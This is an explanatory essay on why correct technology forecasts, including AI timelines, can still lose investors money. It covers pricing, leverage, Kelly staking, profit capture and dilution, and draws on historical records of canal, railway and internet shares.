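# Investing on technology forecasts: the track record, and what it means for acting on AI timeline beliefs

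## Three questions that are easily confused

Technology-narrative investing means buying a basket of assets because of a forecast about a technology, with little regard for the basket's price. Investors have backed such forecasts about railways, cars, the internet, genomics, clean energy and, more recently, artificial intelligence. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Todd found that AI advanced faster in the 18 months to October 2026 than almost every forecaster had expected. Yet Situational Awareness, a fund that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner built on a forecast of fast AI progress, lost 67% of its value in July 2026 (Sen and Saini, 2026).

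The two facts look contradictory because three questions are easily confused, and a yes to one does not imply a yes to the others. Did the technology arrive as forecast? Did the investment beat its benchmark, meaning the broad market over the same dates? Were the forecaster's probabilities well calibrated, so that events given a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time?

### What counts as arrival

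An AI timeline is a person's set of probabilities for when AI of a stated level of ability will arrive, such as 20% by 2028 and 50% by 2035. The level matters as much as the dates. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI with the mental range of a well-educated adult, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has defined it as the ability to create a billion-dollar company. In September 2026, Huang declared that OpenAI's model Astra had reached AGI. The economist Basil Halperin replied that by the stricter standard "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI" (Roytburg, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, 2026).

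Transformative AI is a stricter standard, meaning AI that changes economic growth or human survival on at least the scale of the industrial revolution. In Todd's tally, AI passed test after test of ability years earlier than forecast. It has not yet had a large effect on output or employment, as most forecasters had expected. So by late 2026, AI was more capable than forecast but not yet transformative.

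One forecast can even be too early on one measure and too late on another. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, described AI reaching superintelligence during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, found measurable progress running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. But the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, and by Todd's count Anthropic was then earning around $65 billion.

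Vaguer forecasts come true more easily. In 1996 the futurologist George Gilder predicted that within five years online learning would give the poorest American children better opportunities than rich suburban children had at the time, and would drive Harvard out of business, as Edward Chancellor, a historian of financial bubbles, recalls in the second half of Grantham's *Valuing AI* (2026). The internet did change the world, so a vaguer forecast would have come true, but Gilder's failed.

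### What a share price contains

A share is a claim on part of a company's future profits, and its price is what buyers will pay today for the profits they expect. The simplest formula for the price is P = D/r, where D is the yearly profit per share that investors expect and r is the yearly return they require, which rises and falls with interest rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish use this formula in an appendix to an essay on AI and interest rates.

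Suppose investors expect a company to earn $5 a share every year and require a 5% return, so the share costs $100. If a new technology leads everyone to expect $10 a year instead, the price rises to $200 before the company has earned any more. Someone who buys at $200 and turns out to be right collects $10 a year, which is still 5%. If profits reach only $8, the share is worth $160, 20% less than the buyer paid, even though profits grew by 60%. A forecast is "priced in" when buyers are already paying for it.

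The efficient market hypothesis generalises this. It is the claim that prices already reflect available information, so nobody can reliably make extra profit by trading on it. If the hypothesis is true, even an accurate public forecast is worth nothing to a trader.

Prices can also reflect forecasts that turn out to be wrong. *No one can price tech revolutions*, in The Pioneer, summarises a magazine analysis which found that investors have several times sold American and European tobacco shares for fear of e-cigarettes, and that the shares recovered each time. Anyone who bought during the scares profited from the sellers' mistaken forecast. Selling may still have been reasonable, since a real chance of ruin lowers a share's price even if the ruin never comes.

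### Funds, benchmarks and borrowed money

An index tracks the combined price of a list of shares. The best-known American ones are the Dow Jones Industrial Average and the S&P 500. A fund's benchmark is the index investors compare it with. A thematic fund holds companies tied to one trend or technology instead of the whole market. Many thematic funds are exchange-traded funds (ETFs), baskets of securities that people buy and sell like a single share. Others are hedge funds, private pools of money that can borrow heavily and bet on falling prices.

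The choice of dates can change whether a fund appears to have done well or badly. Situational Awareness did far worse in July 2026 than an index of US technology shares, which fell by more than 7%, but at the end of that month the fund was still up 80% for the year, compared with around 8% for hedge funds in general, according to Reuters' *Hedge funds' 2026 gains dented by tech trades in July, JPMorgan says* (2026).

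Beating an index is also a weaker achievement than it sounds, because a fund can do it simply by taking more risk in a good year. Risk-adjusted return, or alpha, corrects for this: it is the return left after subtracting what the fund's known market exposures would have earned. With the market as the only exposure, the formula is

alpha = R − [S + β × (M − S)]

where R is the fund's return, M the market's, S the return on safe government bills, and β the number of percentage points the fund tends to move when the market moves by one. Take a year in which bills pay 4%, the market returns 20%, and a fund with a β of 1.5 returns 25%. The fund has beaten its benchmark by five points. But its exposure alone would have earned 4 + 1.5 × 16 = 28%, so its alpha is minus three points, and an investor could have done better by holding the market with some borrowed money.

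Leverage means borrowing to hold more assets than one's own money would buy. An investor with $100 who borrows $300 holds $400 of shares, roughly the ratio that Stanciuc reports for Situational Awareness in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value* (2026). A 10% rise then earns 40% on the investor's own money, and a 25% fall wipes it out. In practice the position ends sooner, because lenders demand more cash as prices drop (a margin call), and an investor who cannot pay has to sell at low prices. A leveraged investor can therefore lose money on a correct forecast if the price recovers only after the forced sale.

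### Calibration

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and outcomes over many forecasts, so it is hard to judge from one success or failure. Todd, for instance, gave AI a 7% chance of solving a problem of Millennium Prize rank, the most famous open questions in mathematics, by December 2027. By Todd's account, AI seems to have done so in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Todd calls the estimate "woefully off", and it may well have been, but about 7% of the events to which a calibrated forecaster gives a 7% chance do happen.

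Todd's forecasts with stated ranges make a slightly better test. Three of the five outcomes fell inside the range, and two fell far outside because AI moved faster than forecast. If Todd meant each range to contain the truth 80% of the time, and the questions were independent, a calibrated forecaster would still score three or fewer about a quarter of the time. But all five depend on the pace of AI, so one misjudgement can cause several misses, which makes the score even weaker evidence about calibration.

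A fund's profit is an even weaker measure of forecast quality, because it also depends on the price paid, the amount borrowed and the date of sale. It doesn't include a probability to check.

### Cases in which the answers differ

Several of the table's examples come from *Mr. Buffett on the stock market* (Buffett and Loomis, 1999), based on talks the investor Warren Buffett gave at the height of the internet boom. The table adds one from the British railway boom and one that depends on the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus expected inflation. Only the railway forecast was made by an actual forecaster, an anonymous newspaper writer. The others are forecasts that an investor of the time could have believed.

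| Forecast | Outcome | What investors got | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railways are no mania (Britain, 1836–37) | Right in the long run | Railway shares fell by half soon afterwards | Grantham |
| Cars will transform America (early 1900s) | Right | At least 2,000 makes dwindled to three US companies, themselves unimpressive investments | Buffett and Loomis |
| US output will grow very fast (1964–81) | Right: up 370% | The Dow went from 874 to 875 | Buffett and Loomis |
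| US output will keep up that pace (1982–98) | Wrong: it less than tripled | The Dow went from 875 to 9,181 | Buffett and Loomis |
| Transformative AI will arrive by 2026 and push up real interest rates (2021) | Wrong on the date | Real rates rose three to four points, so a bet on higher rates paid | Roytburg |

The two rows about output show how much the r in P = D/r can matter. Long-term US government bonds paid just over 4% at the end of 1964 and more than 15% by late 1981, so investors demanded far more from shares as well, and that cancelled the growth. After 1982 rates fell back towards 5% while profits rose from 3.5% of national output to nearly 6%. (The output figures include inflation and the Dow figures leave out dividends, but neither adjustment closes a gap of that size.)

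Aviation followed the same pattern as cars. Buffett estimated that US airlines had collectively made no money from the industry's start to 1992 (reprinted in Value Investing World, 2008). He chose these industries to temper investors' expectations in 1999, so they show only that a technology can arrive without good returns for investors. Estimating how often this happens would require a sample that wasn't chosen to make a point.

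The AI row also needs care, because someone who bet on rising real rates in 2021 would have earned part of the money for roughly the right reason and part for reasons unrelated to AI. Halperin attributes some of the rise to big technology companies' spending on data centres, which now runs at around 2% of US output a year.

### Traders and sceptics on AI

People who trade on AI timelines claim that most investors underrate how fast AI will advance. Aschenbrenner made this argument to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024, shortly before starting the fund. Patel asked why analysts were not already broke if charts of AI progress implied far more spending on chips and power than they expected. Aschenbrenner answered that some groups of smart people, such as those in San Francisco, "have alpha over the rest of society in seeing the future". He cited Covid as the precedent, saying that a similar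 group saw the pandemic coming, bet against the market and did very well. This is one episode, and Aschenbrenner was raising money on the strength of it. One of the fund's investors later told the Fortune reporter Sharon Goldman (2025) that Aschenbrenner saw the world's most liquid markets as the only way to profit fully from AGI.

*AGI and the EMH*, by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, gives a more careful version. It argues that the prospect of transformative AI should raise long-term real interest rates, because people who expect either runaway growth or extinction have little reason to save. At the end of 2022 the US 30-year real rate was only 1.6%. So either transformative AI is a long way off, or investors are badly wrong and there is easily $1 trillion to be made in US government bonds alone. The essay leaves both possibilities open but treats market efficiency as a reasonable starting assumption.

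Sceptics mostly grant that AI matters, but some say that share prices already reflect the forecast. Grantham, a veteran fund manager, thinks AI may be as important as the railways but that US shares are in a bubble, which Grantham defines as a price two standard deviations above its long-term trend. By Grantham's count, every earlier bubble in large developed stock markets had fallen back to trend. The current one, which Grantham dates to a peak in December 2021, had not done so four years later, which is a real weakness in the rule. *Buying the Haystack Might Not Work This Year* (Dubach, 2026) compares two investment firms. Andreessen Horowitz points to AI revenue and earnings growth, while AQR's valuation models imply modest returns from expensive US shares. Dubach notes that both firms have commercial reasons for their view.

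Other sceptics expect the buyer to hold the wrong asset. Morningstar warns that nobody can yet tell how the value AI creates will be shared out, and that it is hard to pick winners as events unfold. In their appendix, Chow and colleagues add that governments might seize the profits of a company that built transformative AI, and that an index of listed shares leaves out private companies. The two leading AI developers were still private in September 2026. A reader replied beneath the appendix that most chipmakers are listed and benefit whoever wins, and that Nvidia had risen by about 161% in less than a year. This is a strong objection, but because of Nvidia's size, buying it is now a different bet. When trading resumed after Huang's announcement about Astra, the data-centre company CoreWeave rose 15% and Nvidia fell 2%.

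The traders concede much of this. Aschenbrenner told Patel that a fund has to get the sequence of bets right, starting with Nvidia, and that rising real interest rates would eventually lower share prices. The two sides still disagree about which forecast today's prices reflect. Halperin thinks prices match the general public's view, which a survey put at about half a percentage point of extra growth a year from AI. If so, chip shares could already reflect a large but ordinary AI boom while bond prices don't reflect explosive growth, and each side would be right about a different market.

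### What each kind of evidence can settle

Theory can explain how investors lose money on a correct forecast, but not how often that happens. Long-run price histories give the returns on whole industries such as railways and cars, but there have been few such industries, and the best records are of the survivors. Studies that count every thematic fund, including those that closed, are the strongest evidence on whether these funds as a group trail their benchmarks, but they provide little evidence on whether the forecasts behind the funds were right. Case histories of the internet, genomics and clean energy can separate bad timing from a high price or a poor choice of company, but writers tend to choose dramatic cases.

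Bond prices are evidence of what investors as a whole expect from AI, provided the link between growth and interest rates holds. The results of investors who traded on AI timelines are the most direct test of their own claim, but a limited one, because they cover only a handful of people during a single boom. Statistics can show how long a trading record must be to count as good evidence about a forecaster's probabilities.

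## Theory: why a correct technology forecast can lose money

Investors who correctly forecast that a technology will succeed can still lose money, for four main reasons. They may pay a price that already reflects its success. The gains may go to users, rivals or later entrants. Companies may issue so many new shares that each existing share is a claim on a smaller part of the profits. And investors may start to demand a higher return on the shares just as the technology spreads, which lowers share prices.

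### When the price already reflects the forecast

Prediction markets sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If the event has a 50% chance of happening, the contract is worth $0.50 on average. An investor who correctly forecasts that chance and pays $0.30 has an expected return of 0.50/0.30 − 1, or +67%. With the same forecast, an investor who pays $0.60 has an expected return of −17%.

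A single outcome doesn't show whether a bet was good. The investor who paid $0.60 makes a 67% profit if the event happens, even though the same purchase would lose money over many repeats. The investor who paid $0.30 made a good bet but loses the full $0.30 if the event doesn't happen.

To make money, then, an investor needs a probability that is more accurate than the market's.

*Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) showed that if every trader sizes bets by a standard rule called the Kelly criterion, the market price equals the average of the traders' probabilities, weighted by their wealth. For example, if two equally rich traders put the probability of an event at 50% and 10%, the price is $0.30. The trader who believes 50% is therefore betting against someone who thinks the event is very unlikely, and should ask what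 that person knows.

The same theory gives a reason to trust the market price. Traders with better forecasts win money from the others, so their opinions gradually count for more in the price, and over a long series of bets that pay out, the market's forecasts become almost as good as the best trader's. But transformative AI would arrive only once, so no earlier round of the same bet can have moved money towards the people who judge it best. The argument for trusting the market is therefore weaker for AI than for elections or football matches.

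### How much to stake at a good price

Even at $0.30 the investor shouldn't put everything into the contract. The Kelly criterion is the rule that makes wealth grow fastest over a long run of bets. For a $1 contract, the share of wealth it prescribes is

(p − m) / (1 − m)

where p is the investor's probability and m the price. Here that is (0.50 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30), or 29%.

Staking 100% gives the highest average result, about 165 times the starting money after ten such bets in a row. But that average comes entirely from the one gambler in 1,024 who wins all ten bets and then has about 169,000 times the starting money. The other 1,023 are left with nothing. A gambler who stakes 29% each time and wins five of the ten ends up with 2.4 times the starting money.

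The table gives the typical growth in wealth per bet for an investor who pays $0.30 and believes the chance of winning is 50%. Typical growth is the growth when the investor wins exactly as often as the true probability implies. The last column assumes that the market's probability is correct.

| Share of wealth staked | If the true chance is 50% | If the true chance is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 14% (half the Kelly stake) | +6.9% | −2.1% |
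| 29% (the Kelly stake) | +9.1% | −7.9% |
| 57% (twice the Kelly stake) | 0% | −29% |
| 100% | Ruin | Ruin |

An investor who stakes twice the Kelly amount gets no long-run growth, even with a correct forecast and a price 40% below fair value. Staking half the Kelly amount gives up about a quarter of the growth but cuts the typical loss from a wrong forecast by nearly three quarters. Beygelzimer and colleagues explain that the half stake is mathematically the same as moving one's belief halfway to the market's, here from 50% to 40%, and then betting the full Kelly amount. They add that a trader who faces fully rational opponents should in theory adopt the market's belief and not bet, because the price would already reflect everything the trader knows.

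The formula doesn't apply directly to shares, because they don't pay a fixed $1 and rarely go to zero. But an investor can still have the right forecast, buy at a good price, and lose money by betting too much. Borrowing to invest increases that danger.

### Who keeps the gains

A new technology creates value for everyone who uses it, but shareholders receive only the part that becomes company profits. William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, estimated the extra profit, above a normal return on investment, that companies earned from innovation in the US economy outside farming from 1948 to 2001. *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus 2005) concluded that producers kept only a tiny fraction of the value their advances created. Nordhaus's 2004 working paper put the share at about 2.2%, and later economists often round it to about 3%. Consumers got nearly all the rest through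 lower prices and better products.

A correct technology forecast can lose money if investors overestimate how much of the technology's value companies will keep, a mistake Nordhaus attributes to investors in the 1990s. An alchemist who learns to turn lead into gold will not become fabulously rich, because gold will no longer be scarce. Similarly, computing power became vastly cheaper during the twentieth century, and competition passed most of the benefit to buyers. Yet by early 2000 the market value of computer-related companies had risen from almost nothing to more than $4 trillion. If those companies kept 2.2% of the value of their innovations, justifying that market value would require innovations worth about $180 trillion to society, many times a year's US output. The comparison is a little unfair because part of the $4 trillion paid for ordinary profits, but that can't account for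 such a large gap.

Britain's railways are an older example. John Kay's *Tracking the net effect of innovation*, written during the internet boom of 1999, follows the shares of the Great Western Railway, which Kay, an economist, considers one of the best railway investments available. The first subscribers paid £100 a share in 1835 and could have sold in August 1845 for £224, a price the shares never reached again. Those who held until 1913 earned a total return of about 5% a year. Investors in the less successful Northampton and Banbury Junction line never received any money.

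Forecasters who predicted that railways would transform the economy were right. According to Kay, the historian Gary Hawke estimated that the benefits of British rail passenger services alone were five times the railway companies' total earnings. Competition and regulation steadily reduced the companies' profit margins, and hurt the successful companies most, because a company that wins the market attracts the most rivals and the most government attention. Kay also notes that a railway was harder to copy than most internet businesses, so its owners were better placed than most to defend their profits.

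Generative AI has so far fitted the pattern for consumers. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,908 American users in March 2026, offering each a random sum between $1 and $500 to give up all AI chatbots for a month. They estimated from the share who accepted at each price that access was worth an average of $124.50 a month, or $172 billion a year across 115 million users. Consumers worldwide paid AI companies an estimated $14.2 billion in 2025. By July 2026 the annual value to American users had risen to $183 billion, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, because more people were using the tools, although the value per user had slipped slightly since March.

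These figures are rough. The offers were hypothetical, and the average depends on a minority of heavy users: the median user would give up the tools for about $11 a month. On the other hand, 12% of people refused even $500, so the average may be too low. The larger problem for an investor is that the $14.2 billion leaves out sales to businesses, where AI companies now earn a great deal. The survey leaves out the benefit to those businesses as well, so nobody can yet say what share of AI's total value the AI companies keep. (Revenue also overstates what shareholders receive, because most of it may go on chips, power and staff.)

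There are two reasons to doubt that Nordhaus's figure applies today. First, the data end in 2001, and companies' share of income has grown since 1980. Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026) reports that corporate profits rose from 7.2% of US income in 1980 to 11.7% in the third quarter of 2025, while employees' share fell from 58% to 51.4%. These figures don't measure how much of the value of innovation companies keep, and much of the change could have other causes, but the change doesn't fit the idea that competition always passes the gains on to the public. Second, 2.2% is an average over thousands of companies, and a few could keep far more. The average shows only that picking an important technology is not enough, and an investor who could also pick those companies in advance would do well.

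### New shares and new companies

Suppose a company has 100 million shares and makes $500 million a year, or $5 a share. It sells 50 million new shares to pay for data centres, and profits rise 40% to $700 million. Each share now earns $4.67, which is 7% less than before. An investor who correctly predicted the 40% growth still ends up with lower earnings per share, an effect economists call dilution.

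Dilution hurts existing shareholders only when the company earns too little on the money it raises or sells the new shares too cheaply. If it sells them at an inflated price, existing shareholders gain at the buyers' expense. During a boom, early shareholders may therefore come out ahead while those who buy late, and pay for the expansion, lose money.

The same thing happens to the stock market as a whole, even if no existing company issues new shares. Much of a country's growth comes from companies that don't exist yet or haven't yet sold shares to the public. An investor who owned every listed American company in 1990 owned no part of Amazon, which went public in 1997, and had to put in new money to buy its shares. Bernstein and Arnott found in *Earnings Growth* (2003) that American share prices and dividends grew two percentage points a year more slowly than the economy during the twentieth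 century. Over thirty years, an economy growing 3% a year becomes 2.4 times as large, while dividends per share growing 1% a year rise by only about a third.

Shareholders still collect dividends in the meantime, so they can earn good returns despite slower growth. But they can't assume that a technology that speeds up economic growth will also make their shares grow faster. For example, the owner of an index fund will have to buy the leading private AI developers at whatever price the market sets when they list.

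Comparisons between countries also support this. Ritter's *Economic growth and equity returns* (2005) found a negative correlation between growth in income per person and real stock returns from 1900 to 2002. Marginal Revolution's *Growth and Stocks Seem Unrelated* (2005) reports that the correlation was −0.37, and that one this strong would occur by chance about 16% of the time if there were no link. For 19 countries from 1970 the correlation was −0.08, and for another 13 from 1988 it was 0.02. The data are too thin to show that growth is bad for shareholders, but they make it hard to believe that fast growth reliably helps them.

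Ritter gives two reasons why a country's growth may not benefit its shareholders, and both bear on technology forecasts. Money and workers that go into new companies don't raise the dividends of old ones. And technological change raises profits only where companies have lasting monopolies, which Ritter thinks are rare. On this account, a fast-growing country is a good investment only if its shares are cheap. The evidence is indirect for a fund that holds AI companies, because it concerns countries rather than industries, and an investor can buy into a new industry more directly than into a country's growth.

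### Why shares can fall as a technology succeeds

Prices can also fall because the return investors require, r in the formula P = D/r, rises. *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pastor and Veronesi, 2005) presents a mathematical model in which this happens to new-technology companies as a normal part of success, even when investors are rational.

The model begins with an economy that runs on an old technology. A new one appears. Investors' best guess is that it would make no difference to productivity, but the true effect could be several percentage points a year in either direction. Converting the whole economy would be expensive and irreversible, so investors first try the technology in a "new economy" too small to affect their total wealth. The trial costs them nothing and gives them the option to adopt the technology later if the results are good.

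As results come in, investors revise their estimate of the gain. They convert the whole economy only if the estimate reaches

−ln(1 − κ)/A + ½(γ − 1)Aσ²

where κ is the cost of converting, as a fraction of all capital; γ measures how much investors dislike risk; σ is the remaining uncertainty about the gain; and A is a number slightly smaller than the years left in which to enjoy it. With the baseline values in the paper, the threshold works out at just under four percentage points of extra productivity a year. It is that high because adoption is a gamble with everybody's money.

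The price of the new companies depends on how likely adoption is. While adoption is unlikely, an investor with a thousand other holdings doesn't demand extra return for the companies' risk, because the failure of one small experiment barely affects the portfolio. Uncertainty about growth also makes the shares more valuable, because with compounding, faster growth than expected adds more than equally slower growth takes away. Capital with equal odds of growing 0% or 10% a year for twenty years ends up 3.9 times as large on average, compared with 2.7 times for capital that grows a steady 5%.

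As adoption becomes likely, the same uncertainty spreads to the whole economy. If the technology then disappoints, every company and every wage is hurt at once, so investors cannot avoid the loss by holding other shares. They therefore want a higher return to hold anything whose value depends on the technology, and its price falls. In the formula for the new companies' price, the uncertainty term changes from +½A²σ² to ½(1 − 2γ)A²σ². With the paper's baseline risk aversion of γ = 4, the new term is negative and seven times as large. At the threshold, for the same estimate of productivity, the shares are worth about a fifth as much if the economy adopts the technology as if it does not.

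Good news about the technology raises the new companies' expected profits, but it also makes adoption more likely, which raises the return investors require. Early on, the effect on profits is larger and share prices climb. Near adoption, the effect on required returns is larger, and further good news pushes prices down. The rise and fall looks like a bubble. Shares in the old economy also fall, though by less.

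Pastor and Veronesi simulated 50,000 technologies, of which only about 2% were adopted. In those cases the average ratio of market value to book value (roughly, what the companies had invested) fell by 2.9 points from its peak over five years, and in one case in twenty it fell by more than 7.8 points. In a faster version meant to resemble the internet, the new companies' market value rose fivefold and then fell by half. Someone who bought at the start still had two and a half times the original money, but someone who bought at the peak lost half, even though the technology was adopted across the economy.

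### Why these bubbles are visible only afterwards

Investors in the model never expect a crash. They always expect a fair return for the risk, and averaged over all 50,000 technologies they get it. The rise and fall appears only when someone selects, in hindsight, the 2% of technologies that succeeded. A technology that succeeded must have brought a run of good news that investors could not have expected. This news also made adoption likely, which raised the returns investors required. Historians make the same selection when they study railways and the internet, because they know how things turned out and investors at the time did not.

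This matters for anyone with an AI timeline. Suppose an investor knows better than the market that a technology will take over. According to the model, the knowledge is worth a lot early on, while the market still thinks adoption unlikely. Once others agree, the same knowledge is worthless, and holding the shares until the forecast comes true can mean giving back much of the profit. The investor needs to know when everybody else will be convinced, which is a different question from when the technology will arrive. (The rise in real interest rates that Chow and colleagues expect from transformative AI would lower share prices through the same r.)

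### Tests on the internet and the railroads

Pastor and Veronesi compared the model with two real cases. For the internet, they used the technology-heavy Nasdaq index to represent the new economy and companies on the New York and American stock exchanges to represent the old economy. The Nasdaq quadrupled between 1996 and March 2000 and was back at its 1996 level by October 2002, while old-economy shares rose and fell much less.

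The stronger evidence is about risk. Between 1997 and mid-2002 the Nasdaq's β, its sensitivity to the rest of the market, doubled from 1.0 to 2.0. From 1995 to 2002 its annual volatility, the usual size of its price swings, rose from 11% to 47%, while the older companies' volatility rose from 8% to 21%. Risk follows the same pattern in the model and is highest at the moment of adoption. US productivity growth then rose from 1% in 2002 to 2.5% in 2004 and 2005, as the model also predicts.

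The railroad test covers the United States from 1830 to 1861. It is the harder of the two tests because Pastor and Veronesi knew of the internet crash when they designed the model but believed nobody had analysed railroad share prices before. Early critics doubted that railroads could carry heavy freight cheaply and warned that engine sparks would set fire to buildings and fields. These doubts faded in the 1850s, when the network grew from 9,021 to 30,626 miles and the first railroad bridge crossed the Mississippi. Between June 1853 and October 1857, railroad shares fell 58%, against 34% for other shares. The railroads' β rose from about 0.2 in 1850 to about 1.8 in 1856, then fell back to about 1.0 after 1857. Investors paid $24.90 for each dollar of yearly railroad dividends in 1846 and $6.50 in 1857.

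The railroad data are poor. No month before 1848 has usable returns for more than five railroad companies, and Pastor and Veronesi filled some of the gaps by drawing straight lines between known prices. The banking panic of 1857 may also explain the fall in share prices. It came after an embezzlement at the Ohio Life Insurance and Trust Company and the loss of a large shipment of government gold at sea. Pastor and Veronesi reply that share prices had begun to fall months before the panic, and that the gap between the interest rates on safe and risky company bonds was unusually wide from 1857 to 1859, a sign that investors were demanding more for taking risk.

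A more general weakness is that the model doesn't predict when adoption will happen. For the internet, Pastor and Veronesi inferred the date, 2002, largely from when prices hit bottom and risk peaked. The model was supposed to explain those same facts, so the match in dates is weak evidence for it. The doubling of β is stronger evidence, because it could easily have failed to happen. Both cases were also chosen because they were successes. Pastor and Veronesi cite later work by Hoberg and Phillips, who examined industry booms in general from 1972 to 2004. They found that β rose after booms in competitive industries, but found no support for this pattern in industries that a few companies dominate. That exception may matter for AI, where a few companies dominate both chips and the most advanced models.

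### The case for overoptimism

The older explanation is that investors get carried away. In Nordhaus's version, investors were right that computers and the internet would transform the economy but overestimated how much of the benefit the companies would keep. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary of Nordhaus's research, suggests that this error explains part of the boom in "new economy" shares.

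Overoptimism also explains why companies in the 1990s laid billions of dollars' worth of optical fibre, much of it still unused years later. Pastor and Veronesi's model cannot explain this, because in it investors put only a negligible amount into the new technology before they adopt it. Pastor and Veronesi concede the point and say that irrationality could certainly have played a part. Their best reply is the rise in β, since theories based on investors' mood usually have no role for economy-wide risk. This reply is good but not decisive. If enthusiasm spreads from technology shares to the rest of the market and then collapses, the two will move together more closely on the way down, which would also raise the measured β.

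The two explanations have different implications for a trader. If investors were simply too hopeful, someone who compared prices with plausible profits in 1999 could have known to stay away, as Buffett did. If Pastor and Veronesi are right, the people who stayed away were also gambling, and they look wise only because the technology succeeded and the shares fell. Deciding between the two would take more than a chart of one boom. It would take a list of every technology that investors once got excited about, including those now forgotten, and the prices they paid.

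### From a timeline to a share price

All these problems come together when someone invests based on an AI timeline. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 50% chance that very capable AI arrives by a certain date. If it does, there is a 70% chance that profits in the AI sector rise sharply. If they do, there is a 40% chance that the company the investor bought captures them. The chance that all three happen is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.4, or 14%.

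If the share will be worth 5 times today's price when all three happen and 0.6 times today's price otherwise, its expected value is 0.14 × 5 + 0.86 × 0.6 = 1.216 times today's price, a return of about +22%. If the chance of capture is 20% instead of 40% and everything else stays the same, the joint probability halves to 7%. The expected return then falls to −9%, even though the investor's timeline is just as good.

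The table changes one or two things at a time.

| Change to the example | Chance that all three happen | Value if they do | Value if they don't | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 5.0 | 0.6 | +22% |
| Capture is 20% likely | 7% | 5.0 | 0.6 | −9% |
| Timeline is 25% likely | 7% | 5.0 | 0.6 | −9% |
| Timeline is certain, capture is 20% likely | 14% | 5.0 | 0.6 | +22% |
| Timeline is certain, capture is 10% likely | 7% | 5.0 | 0.6 | −9% |
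| Successful company issues half as many shares again | 14% | 3.3 | 0.6 | −2% |
| Success raises the required return from 5% to 7% | 14% | 3.6 | 0.6 | +2% |
| Investor pays twice as much for the share | 14% | 2.5 | 0.3 | −39% |

The three probabilities are multiplied together, so halving any one of them halves the joint probability. Learning that the timeline is certain rather than 50% likely doubles the joint probability, and so does learning that the company's chance of winning is 40% rather than 20%. The share breaks even at a joint probability of about 9%. If the timeline is 50% likely, the company's chance of capturing the profits has to be at least 26%. If that chance is only 10%, the share isn't worth buying, however confident the investor is about AI.

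Buying a basket of companies makes the result less extreme, which is valuable, but it doesn't raise the expected return above the average of the companies in it. Suppose two companies each have a 20% chance of capturing the profits, and only one of them can. An investor who splits the money equally between them has a 40% chance of owning the winner. In that case, the half in the winner is worth 5 times its cost and the half in the loser 0.6 times, so the basket is worth 2.8 times its cost. The expected return is −9%, the same as for either company alone.

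Capture, the probability that a given company will keep the profits, is the hardest number to estimate. People who study AI have put great effort into timelines and can check some of their forecasts against test results, but there is much less evidence about which company will profit. Nordhaus's 2.2% is a share of the value that an innovation creates, so it can't be used as the probability that a given company wins. The earlier examples from cars and railways suggest that any single company's chance is often low, but they don't show how low.

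The date matters too, even when the forecast is right about everything else. An expected return of 22% is attractive over one year, but over five years it is about 4% a year, roughly what safe government bills paid in the earlier example, and over ten years it is about 2% a year.

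## Long-run price histories of new industries

Price records of once-new industries are the longest-running evidence on how often investors lose money despite a correct technology forecast. In Britain, these records begin with the canals. Some new industries were poor investments for decades, others beat the market, and in several cases the year investors bought mattered more than the industry they chose.

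### British canals and railways

The Global Investment Returns Yearbook is an annual study of share returns by the finance researchers Elroy Dimson, Paul Marsh and Mike Staunton. The 2015 edition (Credit Suisse, 2015) follows industries back to the canal boom. Canals moved goods about 60 times as efficiently as wagons, and more than 60 canal companies sold shares in London between the late eighteenth century and 1824. Canal share prices rose by 140% from 1816 to 1824. The Stockton and Darlington Railway opened in 1825, and canal shares lost more than 70% over the next quarter of a century.

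Anyone who bought canal shares in 1816 and held them throughout lost more than a quarter of their value. The index excludes dividends, so the full return was better, though the three researchers think it was probably low. The buyers were right that canals would beat wagons, but their shares fell because railways then beat canals by a similar margin, which a forecast about canals alone did not predict.

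Railway shares more than doubled in 1835 and then fell almost all the way back. They more than doubled again by 1845, then lost two thirds of their value by 1849. Even so, prices rose by about 3% a year over the quarter century the index covers, and investors also collected dividends.

*Myopic Rationality in a Mania* (Campbell, 2012) uses weekly prices from the 1840s to compare railways that were already running in 1843 with 22 large companies in other businesses. The railway index rose from 1,000 in January 1843 to 1,717 in August 1845, then fell to 734 by the end of 1850, when the index for the other companies stood at 1,126. Railway shares fell even though demand for rail travel was growing. The ten largest railways' receipts rose 44% between 1847 and 1850, but their track more than doubled in length, so each mile earned nearly a third less. The railways had also issued new shares to pay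 for the building, and dividends per share fell.

Campbell then tested whether investors had been irrational. The study compared the dividend yields (dividend divided by price) of railway and other shares in each of 417 weeks. Railway shares look too expensive in 80 of them, but the gap disappears after accounting for how fast dividends grew over the next several years. Campbell concludes that investors forecast dividends well in the short term and badly beyond it. They failed to foresee how much new track companies would build, which is a different question from whether railways would matter.

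### American industries since 1900

The 2015 Yearbook gives returns for 15 US industries since 1900. A dollar invested in the whole US market in 1900, with dividends reinvested, grew to $38,255 by the end of 2014, a return of 9.6% a year. Ten of the 15 industries returned less than that, and shipbuilding and shipping did worst, at 6.4% a year. Tobacco, which was not a new technology in 1900, did best. It returned 14.6% a year, which turned a dollar into $6.2 million.

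Railroads made up 63% of the American market's value in 1900 and make up less than 1% today, yet *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026* (Dimson, Marsh and Staunton, 2026) finds that railroad stocks have returned more than both the market and their newer competitors since 1900. An industry can shrink as a share of the market and still reward its owners. When a railroad pays out its profits as dividends, its market value grows slowly, but its shareholders have the cash. The rest of the market grows partly because new companies sell shares to the public, which earns existing shareholders nothing.

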